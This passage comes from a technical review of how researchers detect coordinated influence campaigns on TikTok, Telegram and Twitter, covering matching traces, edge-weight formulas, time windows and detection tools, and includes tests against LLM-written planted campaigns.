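Reposts would be the easiest to match, but TikTok's research interface doesn't return them in a search for videos. Sound survives best in the other forms of reuse, so Wohlert and colleagues expected it to be the most useful trace.

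Luceri and colleagues used a much larger dataset, about 793,000 videos about the American presidential election that 238,000 users had posted in August and September 2024. They ran each trace separately and inspected the most tightly connected accounts by hand. Three traces carried over well from Twitter:

- Hashtag sequences led to a group of 68 accounts in August, every one of which matched all the others. Their names all started with the name of the same presidential candidate, and they posted within five minutes of one another. Their videos had the same watermark. One sequence of five hashtags appeared in 624 video descriptions.
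- Links, compared by domain, led to 16 accounts in August and 33 in September that promoted a film about another candidate. They used no hashtags at all, so a hashtag trace could never have found them.
- Posting times, in intervals of about five minutes, revealed more accounts promoting that film, including some that had posted no link. They also revealed accounts selling both Republican and Democratic merchandise, and a group asking for donations to families in Gaza whose members had swapped usernames.

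The other traces showed nothing that looked deceptive. People made duets and stitches mostly to argue with politicians and their supporters. Video replies produced a cluster of committed partisans who had similar views but did not post at the same times or use the same material. Comments written under the same news video resembled each other.

Comparing speech failed for a similar reason. The researchers transcribed it with Whisper, a speech-recognition program, and compared embeddings of the transcripts. The network remained very dense even under strict filtering because many users had inserted the same clips from rallies and news programmes.

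Wohlert and colleagues studied 24,463 videos from the two weeks before the June 2024 European Parliament election, each tagged with at least one of nine German party hashtags. They compared transcripts by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. Unlike embeddings, which compare meaning, this method compares wording. They counted two videos as having the same audio if their transcripts scored at least 88 for similarity, and as having partly the same audio if their partial-overlap score was at least 68.

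These cut-offs separated matches from non-matches perfectly in the researchers' test, but the test had only 20 pairs of videos. TikTok supplied transcripts for only 5,690 videos, 23% of the total. The transcripts were still useful because about 70% of the account pairs with the same audio did not share a music identifier.

To compare the images in videos, the researchers took one frame every three seconds and reduced it to a perceptual hash, a short code that changes only slightly when the image does. Two videos matched only if every sampled frame of the shorter one had a near-exact counterpart in the longer one. This worked for different cuts of the same interview but often failed when someone had zoomed in or filled the edges of the screen. It also wrongly matched videos with long stretches of black screen.

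Their traces produced networks of very different sizes:

| Trace | Accounts | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Music identifier | 5,049 | 435,257 |
| Hashtag sequence | 1,240 | 54,574 |
| Identical description | 554 | 6,767 |
| Partly the same audio | 480 | 1,315 |
| Similar video | 425 | 400 |
| Same audio | 186 | 303 |
| Full web address | 13 | 8 |

The music network is the largest because TikTok recommends popular sounds to anyone uploading a video. One of its clusters formed around the song "L'amour Toujours", which German right-wing supporters had adopted. A smaller one formed around an anti-Nazi track. The accounts in both clusters remained active after the election and showed no clear signs of automation. The researchers thought the right-wing cluster was probably people expressing a shared identity through a song.

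Descriptions and hashtags yielded more suspicious groups. In one, most account names combined a woman's first name with a string of digits. The accounts posted talk-show clips with slanted captions, and the same person appeared on several of the accounts. Most had been active only around the election. The hashtag network also contained a party's open campaign and critics who had used the party's hashtag to attack it.

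Link traces gave different results in the two studies partly because the matching rules differed. Wohlert and colleagues required the full address to match, while Luceri and colleagues required only the domain to match, though the American dataset was also about 32 times as large. This difference in size makes it hard to tell whether edit distance is better than embeddings for speech. Neither dataset had labels, so inspecting clusters by hand could confirm that a cluster looked like an operation but could not show how many operations the traces had missed.

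### What AI-written variation does to the traces

Schoch and colleagues attributed copied messages to hired workers pasting text to save effort. A language model removes that incentive, since producing fifty different versions takes no more work than producing one. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives an example from an account tied to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X. The user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and six X accounts that declared no connection to Rybar posted one each. OpenAI could recognise the tweets because it had the generated originals, but an outside analyst could only have compared the six tweets with one another.

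Reworded posts can still share other traces, such as links or the order of hashtags. The same user asked ChatGPT for comments on an article by an outlet that researchers have connected to Rybar. Three Telegram channels each posted one of the comments with a link to the article, so comparing links could have connected the channels. The first group of 68 TikTok accounts kept its hashtags in a fixed order, although more than a third of its videos had AI-generated voices, of nine types, and the accounts sometimes paired the same pictures with altered audio.

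Operators adapt, though. In September, Luceri and colleagues found a group promoting the same candidate with a shorter, reordered set of hashtags. Only 38.2% of its accounts were also detected through hashtag sequences, and the rest were found through their timing. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites research in which coordinated accounts changed their posting intervals and imitated the language of genuine communities.

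The AI-assisted operations caught so far are still recognisable, but operations that vary everything are less likely to be caught. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a Russian operation and to an Iranian operation that had generated batches of comments in English and Persian. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, quotes the company as saying that the operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

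Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested the effect directly by planting campaigns whose members they knew. They took real data from up to 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran in English and Russian, and added 5, 10 or 20 invented channels to the data, not to Telegram itself. Each invented channel published ten ordinary posts a day in the style of a real channel, plus one or four posts that spread a fictional claim. A language model wrote the posts. Depending on the campaign, the channels copied the claim word for word, paraphrased it, split it between English and Russian, or restated it in each channel's own voice (the "persona" campaigns). They posted within five minutes of each other or over six hours.

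The researchers then ran five detectors, four of which are in the table. "Same text" required identical wording within an hour, and "timing" matched posts in the same two-minute intervals. "Shared words" compared vocabulary, and "embeddings" compared meaning with a cut-off of 0.85. Both used a six-hour window. The figures are AUCs, except in the last column, which gives the embedding detector's precision among the ten channels it ranked most suspicious.

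| Campaign of ten channels | Same text | Timing | Shared words | Embeddings | Precision, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, synchronised | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, staggered | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| English and Russian, staggered | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, staggered, vague claims | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| As above, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
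| Persona, staggered, vague claims, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.03 |

The remaining detector, which looked for identical links posted within an hour, worked perfectly when the campaign posts carried a link but was useless otherwise. Exact matching therefore failed once the operator reworded the text, staggered the posts and dropped the link, all of which are easy to do. Embeddings fully made up for this in campaigns that posted four times a day, even across two languages.

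In quiet campaigns, on average only one of the ten top-ranked channels belonged to the campaign, despite an AUC of 0.94. The others were real channels that relay the same sources as one another.

To catch 80% of the quiet persona campaign, the analyst would have to accept false alarms on 16.6% of the 195 real channels, which is about 32 innocent channels for 8 members of the campaign. The detector wrongly flagged about 30% of the channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. Some of these groups are small, so the percentages are rough. Even so, an analyst who lowered the cut-off to find quiet campaigns would mostly flag communities whose members habitually repeat one another.

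Even the results for quiet campaigns may overstate how well detection works. One model wrote all the planted channels' ordinary posts in response to the same news headlines, which could have made the channels resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the campaign. Real operations may use older accounts, several models or human writers.

The researchers also placed campaigns in a simulated Telegram where AI agents ran the ordinary channels too. The embedding detector's AUC there was only about 0.6. The researchers attributed this mainly to how alike the simulated channels' posts already were, with a median similarity score about 40 times that of the real channels. The planted channels also published far more ordinary material than before, which diluted the signal. A simulation with one model exaggerates the problem, since real users write with many models or none. Still, if more genuine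 posts come from language models, similar wording will become weaker evidence that two accounts are working together.

Some simulated channels that followed a planted channel began to repeat its story in their own words. In the two runs with a paraphrased campaign, the embedding detector wrongly flagged 64 to 66 ordinary channels, 11 of which had been persuaded in this way.

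## Turning shared items into an edge weight

Once the analyst has decided what counts as a match, each account has a list of the items it used. The analyst then turns each pair of lists into one number, the edge weight. *Setting the clock* (2026), a study of how time limits affect detection, describes two common ways to do this: counting the actions that two accounts share, and comparing their lists with a similarity score. Counting is more common. Mannocci and colleagues cite 44 works that count shared actions and 23 that use cosine similarity. Of the 23, 16 combine it with TF-IDF, which gives rare items more weight than popular ones.

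### A worked example

Suppose that an analyst has collected 1,000 accounts and compares them by reposts. Of these accounts, 500 reposted a post called V and 400 reposted W. Only five reposted R, and only five reposted S. Four of the accounts did the following:

| Account | Posts it reposted |
|---|---|
| A | V, W, R |
| B | V, W, S |
| C | V |
| D | V, R |

A and B have two posts in common, V and W. A and D also have two in common, V and R, but only three other accounts reposted R.

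The simplest weight is the raw count of shared items, which is 2 for both pairs. Some versions also count repeated use. *Coordinated Information Campaigns on Social Media* (2023), for example, bases the weight on the total number of times two accounts shared the same hashtags, links or keywords.

The Jaccard coefficient divides the count by the number of different items that at least one of the two accounts used:

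Jaccard = shared items / items that either account used

A and B reposted four different posts between them and have two in common, so their score is 2/4 = 0.50. A and D also have two in common but reposted only three between them, so their score is 2/3 = 0.67.

For cosine similarity, the analyst writes each account as a vector, a list of numbers with one place for every item. In a binary vector, the number is 1 if the account used the item and 0 if it did not. The cosine formula then simplifies to

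binary cosine = shared items / √(items of one account × items of the other)

This gives 2/√(3 × 3) = 0.67 for A and B, and 2/√(3 × 2) = 0.82 for A and D.

Jaccard and binary cosine both rank the pair A and D higher, but only because D reposted less than B. Neither formula accounts for an item's popularity, so if D had reposted V and W instead of V and R, its scores with A would have been the same.

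A count vector holds the number of times the account used each item. Using counts instead of binary values makes no difference for reposts if an account reposts a given post only once, but it does for links and hashtags. Suppose one account used hashtag A 10 times and hashtag B once, and another used A once and B 10 times. Their binary cosine is 1, because they used the same two hashtags. With counts, it drops to (10 + 10)/101 = 0.20. An account that used A 20 times and B twice would still score 1 with the first account, since cosine similarity depends on proportions, not totals.

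### Weighting by rarity

TF-IDF stands for "term frequency–inverse document frequency" and comes from text search, where the items are words and documents take the place of accounts. The term frequency is the number of times the account used the item. The inverse document frequency is

IDF = ln(N/n)

where N is the number of accounts in the collection, n is the number that used the item, and ln is the natural logarithm. The analyst multiplies the two and then computes the cosine as before.

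In the example, V has an IDF of ln(1,000/500) = 0.69 and W has ln(1,000/400) = 0.92. R and S both have ln(1,000/5) = 5.30. With the places in the order V, W, R, S, the vectors are:

| Account | V | W | R | S | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0.92 | 5.30 | 0 | 5.42 |
| B | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0 | 5.30 | 5.42 |
| D | 0.69 | 0 | 5.30 | 0 | 5.34 |

For A and B, the numerator of the cosine formula is 0.69² + 0.92² = 1.32 and the denominator is 5.42 × 5.42 = 29.4, so their similarity is 0.045. For A and D, the numerator is 0.69² + 5.30² = 28.6 and the denominator is 5.42 × 5.34 = 29.0, so their similarity is 0.99.

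The difference is so large because the formula multiplies an item's values in the two vectors, which squares its IDF. R's IDF is nearly eight times V's, so R counts about 58 times as much. R also makes up about 96% of the squared length of A's vector, so A's score with any other account depends almost entirely on whether that account also reposted R.

A simpler way to discount popular items comes from Mark Newman's research on scientific collaboration. He measured the tie between two researchers by adding 1/(n − 1) for each paper they wrote together, where n is the paper's number of authors. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) applies the same sum to social media items, with accounts in place of authors. A and B get 1/499 + 1/399 = 0.0045, and A and D get 1/499 + 1/4 = 0.25. This weight falls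 faster with popularity than IDF does, but because it is a sum, it still grows as two accounts share more items.

| Measure | A and B | A and D | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 2 | 2 | Many shared items |
| Jaccard | 0.50 | 0.67 | Few items that only one account used |
| Binary cosine | 0.67 | 0.82 | Many shared items for the accounts' level of activity |
| Newman's weight | 0.0045 | 0.25 | Many shared items that few others used |
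| TF-IDF cosine | 0.045 | 0.99 | Sharing the rarest items on each list |

The usual reason for choosing TF-IDF, given in *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021), is that it discounts viral tweets by influencers and emphasises reposts of unpopular ones. Pacheco and colleagues chose a measure for each type of trace, using TF-IDF cosine for reposts and posting times and the Jaccard coefficient for images. For account names, they counted the handles that both accounts had used, since they treated any shared handle as suspicious in itself.

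### Busy accounts and thin evidence

Raw counts of shared items favour hyperactive accounts. For example, two party enthusiasts who each reposted 2,000 posts in a month might have 40 in common, while two other accounts reposted the same 12 posts and nothing else. The enthusiasts rank higher by raw count, although 98% of what each of them reposted was different. Their cosine similarity is only 0.02, while the other pair's is 1.

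Plain counting of shared reposts also did badly in a benchmark that Iannucci and colleagues ran on the 26 labelled campaigns collected by Seckin and colleagues. It came last of 20 methods, with an average rank of 15.35, on a precision score that favours large groups made up mostly of labelled accounts. The second-placed method, with an average rank of 3.38, also used counts, but of shared mentions of other users within short time windows. The trace and the time limit evidently matter as much as the formula. Iannucci and colleagues' own repost measure, which combines Newman's weight with a discount for the time between two actions, had an average rank of 5.85. The benchmark does not separate the effect of the weight from that of the discount.

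Normalised scores avoid the bias towards busy accounts, but they still give the maximum to casual users who each reposted only the same viral post. TF-IDF does not help, because it can only shift importance between the items on an account's list, and here there is only one. If C and another account each reposted only the viral post V, both vectors contain a single number, the IDF of V, which cancels out because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula.

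The score of 0.99 for A and D is also less reliable than it looks, because it depends on one obscure post that strangers will sometimes both come across. A pair with 30 rare reposts in common could have the same score. In the TikTok study by Luceri and colleagues, edges of weight 1 joined all 68 accounts in the August hashtag group. Those accounts had repeated one sequence hundreds of times, but a reader could not have inferred this from the weight alone.

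The main protection is the activity threshold. *Structure and Context of Retweet Coordination in the 2022 U.S. Midterm Elections* (2025) includes only accounts with at least 20 reposts in the week studied, and only posts that at least ten accounts had shared. An analyst can also require a minimum number of shared items as well as a minimum score. Even then, the same score is weaker evidence of coordination between busy accounts, because they reach higher similarities by chance alone.

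An operator can lower the normalised similarity between two accounts by padding each with unrelated reposts. Suppose two accounts reposted the same 20 obscure posts, each shared by only five accounts in 1,000, and each account then adds 80 reposts that the other does not make. The count of shared posts stays at 20, but the Jaccard coefficient falls from 1 to 20/180 = 0.11 and the binary cosine falls to 0.20. The TF-IDF score is still 0.94 if the added posts are as popular as V, but it falls to 0.20, the same as the binary cosine, if they are as obscure as the shared ones.

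### Rarity depends on the sample

An item's IDF reflects its popularity in the analyst's collection, which may be quite different from its popularity on the platform. Suppose an activity filter cuts the 1,000 accounts to 20. It keeps A, B and D, and it keeps all five accounts that reposted R and all five that reposted S. Ten of the 20 reposted V and eight reposted W, the same proportions as before, so the IDFs of V and W do not change. The IDF of R and S falls from 5.30 to ln(20/5) = 1.39. The similarity of A and B rises from 0.045 to 0.41, and that of A and D falls from 0.99 to 0.86, although no account's behaviour changed.

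This has a perverse effect when a large share of the collected accounts belongs to an operation, because the more of its accounts share a post, the less that post contributes to linking them. Suppose two operation accounts each reposted R and one obscure post that the other did not. If R has five reposts in the collection, their similarity is 0.50. If the operation instead has 300 of the 1,000 accounts and they all repost R, its IDF drops to 1.20 and the similarity of those two accounts drops to 0.05. Silva and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias in their method, which estimates popularity from data that may include the coordinated accounts.

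If an analyst collected only accounts that quoted one particular Doppelgänger post, all N accounts would have used it, and its weight would be ln(N/N), or zero. Silva and colleagues use ln(1 + N/n) instead, which never falls below ln 2, or 0.69, so a universally shared post would still count, but with the lowest weight of any item. In the example with 1,000 accounts this makes little difference, as A and B would score 0.09 and A and D 0.97.

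One remedy is to estimate popularity from a broader sample or an earlier period, if the analyst can get the posts. Small genuine communities could still be mistaken for coordinated ones, because members of a local club or a minority-language group repost things that hardly anybody else in a national collection has seen, and TF-IDF gives those items high weights.

### From similar texts to one weight

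The formulas above apply to items that either match or do not. Reworded texts are similar to varying degrees, and two accounts may have hundreds of texts to compare. According to Mannocci and colleagues, the studies that compare texts first discard pairs of texts whose similarity is below a cut-off, then either count the remaining pairs or average their similarity scores.

In their study of Twitter operations in six countries, Luceri and colleagues linked two accounts if at least one pair of their tweets had a similarity of 0.7 or more, and set the edge weight to the mean similarity of all such pairs. The TikTok study used the same rule. Averaging ignores the number of matching pairs, so two accounts with a single match at 0.95 get a higher weight than two accounts with 40 matches that average 0.85. Further matches can even reduce the weight. If the first two accounts produce ten more matches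 at 0.75, their average falls from 0.95 to 0.77. The cut-off also means that every weight lies between 0.7 and 1, which leaves little room to separate weak edges from strong ones.

Counting keeps the amount of evidence but loses the closeness of the match, so a pair that barely passes the cut-off counts as much as a word-for-word copy. Counting also favours prolific accounts more strongly than it does with reposts, because the number of possible pairs is the product of the two accounts' post counts. Two accounts with 10 posts each have 100 pairs of texts to compare, and two with 100 posts each have 10,000. If two accounts each post the same slogan ten times, that slogan alone adds 100 to the weight.

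The Twitter study's averaged weights worked poorly. With the cut-off of 0.7, the text trace had an average AUC of 0.47, slightly worse than random ordering, and tuning the cut-off to 0.95 raised it only to 0.52. The other four traces reached between 0.62 and 0.72 after tuning. Averaging was probably only part of the problem, because the study also compared tweets up to a year apart, and in that time two people who discuss the same country's politics can easily write one pair of similar tweets.

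*Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) treats each word as an item and gives every account a TF-IDF vector of its vocabulary, so the ordinary cosine formula applies without comparing pairs of texts. The score covers everything an account wrote and requires no cut-off for individual texts. However, it ignores word order and gives higher scores to accounts that write about the same unusual subject. After the study kept only the strongest 0.001% of edges, the groups left were based on shared reposts and shared vocabulary, and no edges based on hashtags, links or images remained.

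### Comparing compressed histories

Another approach uses the same procedure for every trace. Loru, Di Marco and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression-Based Approach to Detecting Automated and Coordinated Behavior on Social Media*, write each account's activity as a single string of characters and compare two strings with gzip, a common file-compression program. Gzip saves space by replacing a repeated passage with a short reference to its earlier occurrence. If two accounts did much the same things, their strings share many passages, so the compressed size of the two strings joined together is only slightly larger than that of one alone.

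The encoding depends on the behaviour:

- For reposts, the string lists the identifiers of the reposted posts in chronological order. The researchers first convert each identifier into a code of fixed length, so that long identifiers do not count for more. They can add the type of interaction or the original author.
- For text, the string is simply all the account's posts, one after another.
- For timing, the researchers take the gaps between an account's successive actions and divide all the gaps in the dataset into four equal groups, from shortest to longest. The string records the group of each gap as a digit from 1 to 4.

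If C(x) is the compressed length of string x, and xy is x followed by y, the normalised compression distance is

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

and the edge weight is 1 − NCD. Suppose that two strings compress to 400 and 500 bytes. If the joined string compresses to 520 bytes, the distance is (520 − 400)/500 = 0.24 and the weight is 0.76. If the strings have almost nothing in common and the joined string takes 880 bytes, the distance is 0.96 and the weight is 0.04. The result can change slightly when the strings swap places, and occasionally it exceeds 1. Loru and colleagues then treat it as 1 and keep the edge with a token weight of 0.001.

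The formula uses only the two accounts being compared, so it does not discount popular items. Two accounts that reposted the same ten viral posts get as high a weight as two that reposted the same ten obscure ones. The order of actions has some effect, because gzip can encode a long run of identical reposts with fewer references than the same reposts scattered about. Gzip looks for repeats only in the preceding 32 kilobytes, which may be no more than a few hundred tweets, so it can't fully compare accounts with long histories.

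Compression is also slow for large networks. A program that counts shared items can skip pairs of accounts that have none in common, but one that uses compression has to compress a pair's strings to measure their similarity. Loru and colleagues therefore compare each account with a few random accounts already in the network, and then with some neighbours of the best match. On 1,074 accounts from the British election data, one setting took about a tenth of the time of the full comparison. For about 70% of account pairs, it agreed with the full comparison on whether the two accounts belonged in the same group.

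The researchers tested the method on three labelled datasets. They flagged any account that had at least one edge with a distance below a cut-off, and measured the results by F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For example, a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.75 give an F1 of 0.67.

| Dataset | Behaviour compared | Best cut-off | F1 | F1 in an earlier study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
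| Honduran influence operation | Reposts | 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Bots that repost in Italian | Reposts | 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Purchased fake followers | Text | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

Loru and colleagues accept that the method does not outperform existing ones, and recommend it for its flexibility. Only the Honduran data concern an influence operation. The cut-offs are another weakness, because the researchers found the best ones by testing a range of values against the labels. An analyst without labels would not know whether to flag accounts at a weight above 0.7, which worked best for the Honduran data, or above 0.05, which worked best for the fake followers. The exact choice mattered little for Honduras, where every cut-off from 0.2 to 0.6 gave an F1 above 0.82.

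Loru and colleagues also applied the method to the 10,782 British superspreaders, and each of the seven communities that Nizzoli and colleagues had found with TF-IDF overlapped heavily with at least one of the new groups. This suggests that the large political groupings in that network do not depend much on the choice of weight. The weight probably matters more for small groups, where membership depends on a few edges.

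The researchers inspected the groups by hand when the data had no labels. Among the most active commenters under popular American YouTube videos, they found accounts spamming links, accounts that posted only emojis, and scammers promising gifts. In tweets about the COP26 climate conference, they compared 21,990 accounts by timing alone and found a group of 371 that mostly acted at intervals of 90 seconds or less and repeatedly targeted particular accounts or hashtags. Loru and colleagues note that a similar rhythm does not by itself imply coordination.

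Their repost strings preserve the order of an account's actions but not when they happened. Two accounts that reposted the same posts a month apart get the same weight as two that did so within a minute. The same is true of raw counts, Jaccard coefficients and cosine scores unless the analyst limits the time allowed between matching actions.

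## Adding time: how close together actions must be

Most analysts count a match only if both actions fall within a limited period, called the time window. Weber and Falzon (2021), in *Temporal Nuances of Coordination Network Semantics*, give two reasons for this. A short window excludes many coincidences, and it saves computing time because a program compares only posts that are close together in time.

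### Three kinds of window

Mannocci and colleagues sort the windows that researchers use into adjacent, evenly overlapping and action-driven ones.

Adjacent windows divide the timeline into equal blocks. With 15-minute blocks that start on the hour, posts at 14:59:50 and 15:00:05 don't match, even though they are only 15 seconds apart, because a new block begins at 15:00. Posts at 15:00:05 and 15:14:55 do match, although they are almost 15 minutes apart.

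If posts fall at random relative to the window boundaries, the probability that a boundary separates two posts is d/Z, where d is the delay between them and Z is the window length. For a 15-second delay, that is 1.7% with 15-minute windows and 25% with one-minute windows.

Evenly overlapping windows start at regular steps that are shorter than the window. For example, if a 60-second window starts every 15 seconds, each window overlaps the next by 45 seconds, the length minus the step. Two actions no further apart than the overlap always share at least one window, but actions between 45 and 60 seconds apart share one only sometimes. Posts at seconds 16 and 66 both fall in the window from second 15 to second 75. Posts at seconds 14 and 64 are also 50 seconds apart, but no window contains both, because the window that starts at 0 ends at 60 and the next one starts at 15.

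This arrangement requires four times as many windows as adjacent blocks of the same length. It can also inflate the edge weights, because two posts one second apart usually share four windows, and a program that sums results over all windows may count that one match four times.

An action-driven window opens each time someone performs a relevant action, such as sharing a link. Two actions match if the delay between them is no longer than the window. The table gives the chance of a match under each scheme with a 60-second window.

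| Delay | Adjacent | Overlapping, 15-second steps | Action-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| 40 seconds | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 seconds | 17% | 67% | 100% |
| 70 seconds | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even with an action-driven window of 60 seconds, two actions 59 seconds apart can count as a match but two actions 61 seconds apart can't. Iannucci and colleagues avoid this cutoff by using no window and giving a match less weight the longer the delay.

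Time windows in the literature range from one second to 11 days. Mannocci and colleagues attribute part of this spread to the researchers' aims. Covert operations tend to be tightly synchronised, so short windows often detect them, while looser groups such as supporters of a cause need longer ones. The argument is reasonable, but choosing a window this way requires the analyst to know roughly how the accounts behave before looking for them.

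Short windows also take less computing time. Weber and Falzon searched for shared reposts in 1.5 million tweets from the four days of the 2020 Republican National Convention. Their program took under five minutes with a 10-second window and almost nine hours with a 15-minute one.

### Requiring repeated matches

Many coincidences still fall within a time window, so most tools also require repetition. Two accounts count as coordinated if they used the same item within t seconds of each other at least r times. Righetti and Balluff (2024) take the reasoning from Fabio Giglietto and colleagues' 2020 study of link sharing around two Italian elections. Two accounts may share a link at nearly the same moment by coincidence, but they are much less likely to do so repeatedly.

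How much a time limit reduces coincidental matches depends on how quickly people share. If 1,000 readers who have no contact with each other all share the same 20 news links, each at a random moment in the 24 hours after publication, any two readers have about a 0.14% chance of sharing a given link within 60 seconds of each other. Of the 499,500 pairs of readers, about 13,700 would do so for at least one link, 180 for at least two, and only one or two for at least three.

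Readers mostly share a story while it is fresh. If all 1,000 share each link within an hour of publication, the chance of a match on one link rises to 3.3%, and about 13,500 pairs match at least three times. Requiring three matches would then flag as many innocent pairs as requiring one did before. A fixed r therefore gives much weaker protection for breaking news than for material that spreads slowly.

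Operators can evade a short time window t by staggering their reposts. If two accounts under common control repost the same 20 posts, each at a random moment within ten minutes, they have a 92% chance of matching at least twice within 60 seconds. If the operator spreads the reposts over six hours, the chance falls to about 0.5%. Catching such a pair requires a longer t, which also produces more coincidental matches among other accounts.

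### Three software tools

CooRnet, the package that grew out of the work of Giglietto's group, detects coordinated sharing of links and images on Facebook and Instagram. It can estimate t from the data by measuring how quickly the fastest-spreading links gathered their shares, and it keeps the pairs of accounts that matched most often. This method always produces a threshold, because some links spread faster than others even in a dataset with no coordination, so the threshold is not evidence of coordination.

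Righetti and Balluff's CooRTweet applies the same rule to any platform and any item that has an identifier. The user sets the time window t and a minimum participation, which is the number of shares an account needs in the data, whether or not those shares matched another account's. Minimum participation therefore filters accounts by activity and does not set r. The defaults are 10 seconds and two shares, according to the code page *detect groups*.

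CooRTweet expresses r as a percentile of the edge weights. The documentation page *generate coordinated network* gives the default as 0.5, so the package marks edges heavier than the median. In Righetti and Balluff's example, which uses retweets by pro-government accounts in Russia and a ten-minute window, the 99th percentile corresponded to at least three matches. The same percentile might mean two matches in a quiet discussion and 20 in a busy one. A percentile threshold therefore adapts to how active the accounts are, but it selects the heaviest edges even if they are too light to be suspicious.

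The package also scores how evenly two accounts contributed to their edge, since one prolific account can produce most of the matches. A recent version adds a lower limit on the delay, according to the release notes on R-universe, a site that distributes R packages. An analyst could use this limit to look for accounts that regularly post between five and six minutes after one another, for example.

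The third tool is the Coordination Network Toolkit, which handles reposts, links, replies and copied or similar text (Graham, Hames and Alpert, 2024, *The coordination network toolkit*). It centres a window on each message, usually with t = 60 seconds, and lets the analyst choose r. Its edges are directed. If account x posts 100 times within the window and account y posts once, the edge from x to y has a weight of 100 and the edge from y to x a weight of 1. In an undirected network, a spammer would appear strongly tied to every ordinary user who posted at the same time.

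The toolkit is also fast, because it sorts the posts in a database before comparing them. An ordinary laptop took 11 minutes to prepare 7.2 million tweets from one day, then 18 seconds to build a link network with a 300-second window. So a window of several minutes need not take long to compute, though these times are not directly comparable with those of Weber and Falzon's program, because links are rarer than reposts.

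Graham and colleagues tried the toolkit on 9 million tweets about the 2020 protests against American COVID-19 restrictions. They set t to 300 seconds and r to 5, which left 7,280 of the 2.9 million accounts. The largest group reposted messages in favour of reopening cautiously, the opposite of what the protesters wanted. One cluster consisted of 28 Canadian television outlets with the same owner, all of which matched one another. Other clusters were Australian news accounts, supporters of a Greenpeace petition against plastics in Mexico, and Indian tax inspectors campaigning for the right to transfer between offices. Many of the accounts that passed this strict time rule were coordinating openly.

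The Australian cluster also shows how a time window can distort which accounts seem central within a group. The Brisbane account of the 7News network seemed central because it posted more than some of its sister accounts within the 300 seconds and roughly kept pace with others. Graham and colleagues point out that this might be a side effect of automated posting. If a program works through a list of accounts and takes longer than 300 seconds to finish, an account in the middle of the list is close in time to both ends, while the first and last accounts never match each other.

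### What the length of the window changes

*Setting the clock*, published in September 2026, is a direct test of how much these choices matter. The researchers took 14 labelled campaigns from the collection by Seckin and colleagues and compared accounts by reposts only. They tried seven window lengths: 10 seconds, 1 minute, 15 minutes, 1 hour, 6 hours, 12 hours and 1 day. For each length they also tried three strides, or steps between the starts of successive windows. A stride equal to the window's length gives adjacent windows, and they compared this with strides of half and a fifth of the length. Each run had four steps:

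1. Within each window, link any two accounts that reposted the same post, and set the edge weight to the number of posts they had in common.
2. Merge each window's network with the next one, adding the weights of edges that appear in both.
3. Divide each merged network into communities with Louvain, a widely used algorithm for finding groups.
4. Compare the communities with the platform's labels.

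Longer windows revealed more communities in almost every campaign. The table gives the average number of communities per merged network for five campaigns, with adjacent windows.

| Campaign | 10 seconds | 1 hour | 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armenia | 1.4 | 8.3 | 77 |
| China 1 | 2.9 | 38.2 | 576 |
| Egypt and UAE | 1.5 | 3.8 | 14 |
| Qatar | 1.6 | 38.7 | 525.7 |
| Venezuela 1 | 2.5 | 34.0 | 196 |

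Some of this growth is automatic, since a day contains far more reposts than ten seconds. But the typical community stayed about the same size relative to the campaign's accounts. Longer windows mostly revealed additional groups rather than merging everything into a few large ones.

Precision fell as the windows grew. With very short windows, communities of mostly labelled accounts tended to contain hardly anyone else, while longer windows mixed in ordinary users who had reposted the same things over several hours. In the Egypt and UAE campaign and in one from Ghana and Nigeria, these mostly labelled communities appeared in more than 80% of windows, even at short lengths. In the Armenian and first Venezuelan campaigns, they almost never appeared in short windows. An analyst who used only a 10-second window would have seen the first two operations clearly and missed the others.

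The precision figures are too favourable, however, because the researchers averaged them only over windows in which at least one community had a labelled majority. Suppose 100 windows each produce one community of ten accounts. In five windows, nine of the ten accounts are labelled, and in the other 95 all ten are controls. The reported precision would be 0.90, but an analyst without labels would have 100 suspicious groups to investigate, 95 of them innocent. The researchers do report the share of windows that qualified, which would be 5% here, but readers cannot tell from that figure how many false groups the other windows contained.

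Recall is also generous, because it counts a labelled account as found if it belongs to any community, even one made up almost entirely of controls. Louvain assigns every account in the network to a community, so recall amounts to the share of labelled accounts that entered the network by having at least one repost in common with another account during the window. An analyst would still have to work out which community was the operation.

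The stride made very little difference to either measure at the three window lengths for which the researchers plotted it. They conclude that adjacent windows are sufficient for this task and take less computation. The merging in step 2 may explain part of this result, as they acknowledge. Merging only combines existing edges, so it cannot restore a match that a window boundary has split, but it can still put the two accounts in the same community through their links to others. Repetition probably helps too, because accounts that act together dozens of times will lose only some of their matches at the boundaries.

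The study also found little connection between how often members of a community reposted the same things and how many of them were labelled. In the Egypt and UAE campaign, the largest one-minute community consisted almost entirely of labelled accounts for most of the period, yet by the researchers' reading its members rarely had more than one repost in common within a window. Requiring several matches within a single window would have excluded this community. It is safer to use a short window to decide what counts as a match, then count repeated matches over the whole campaign.

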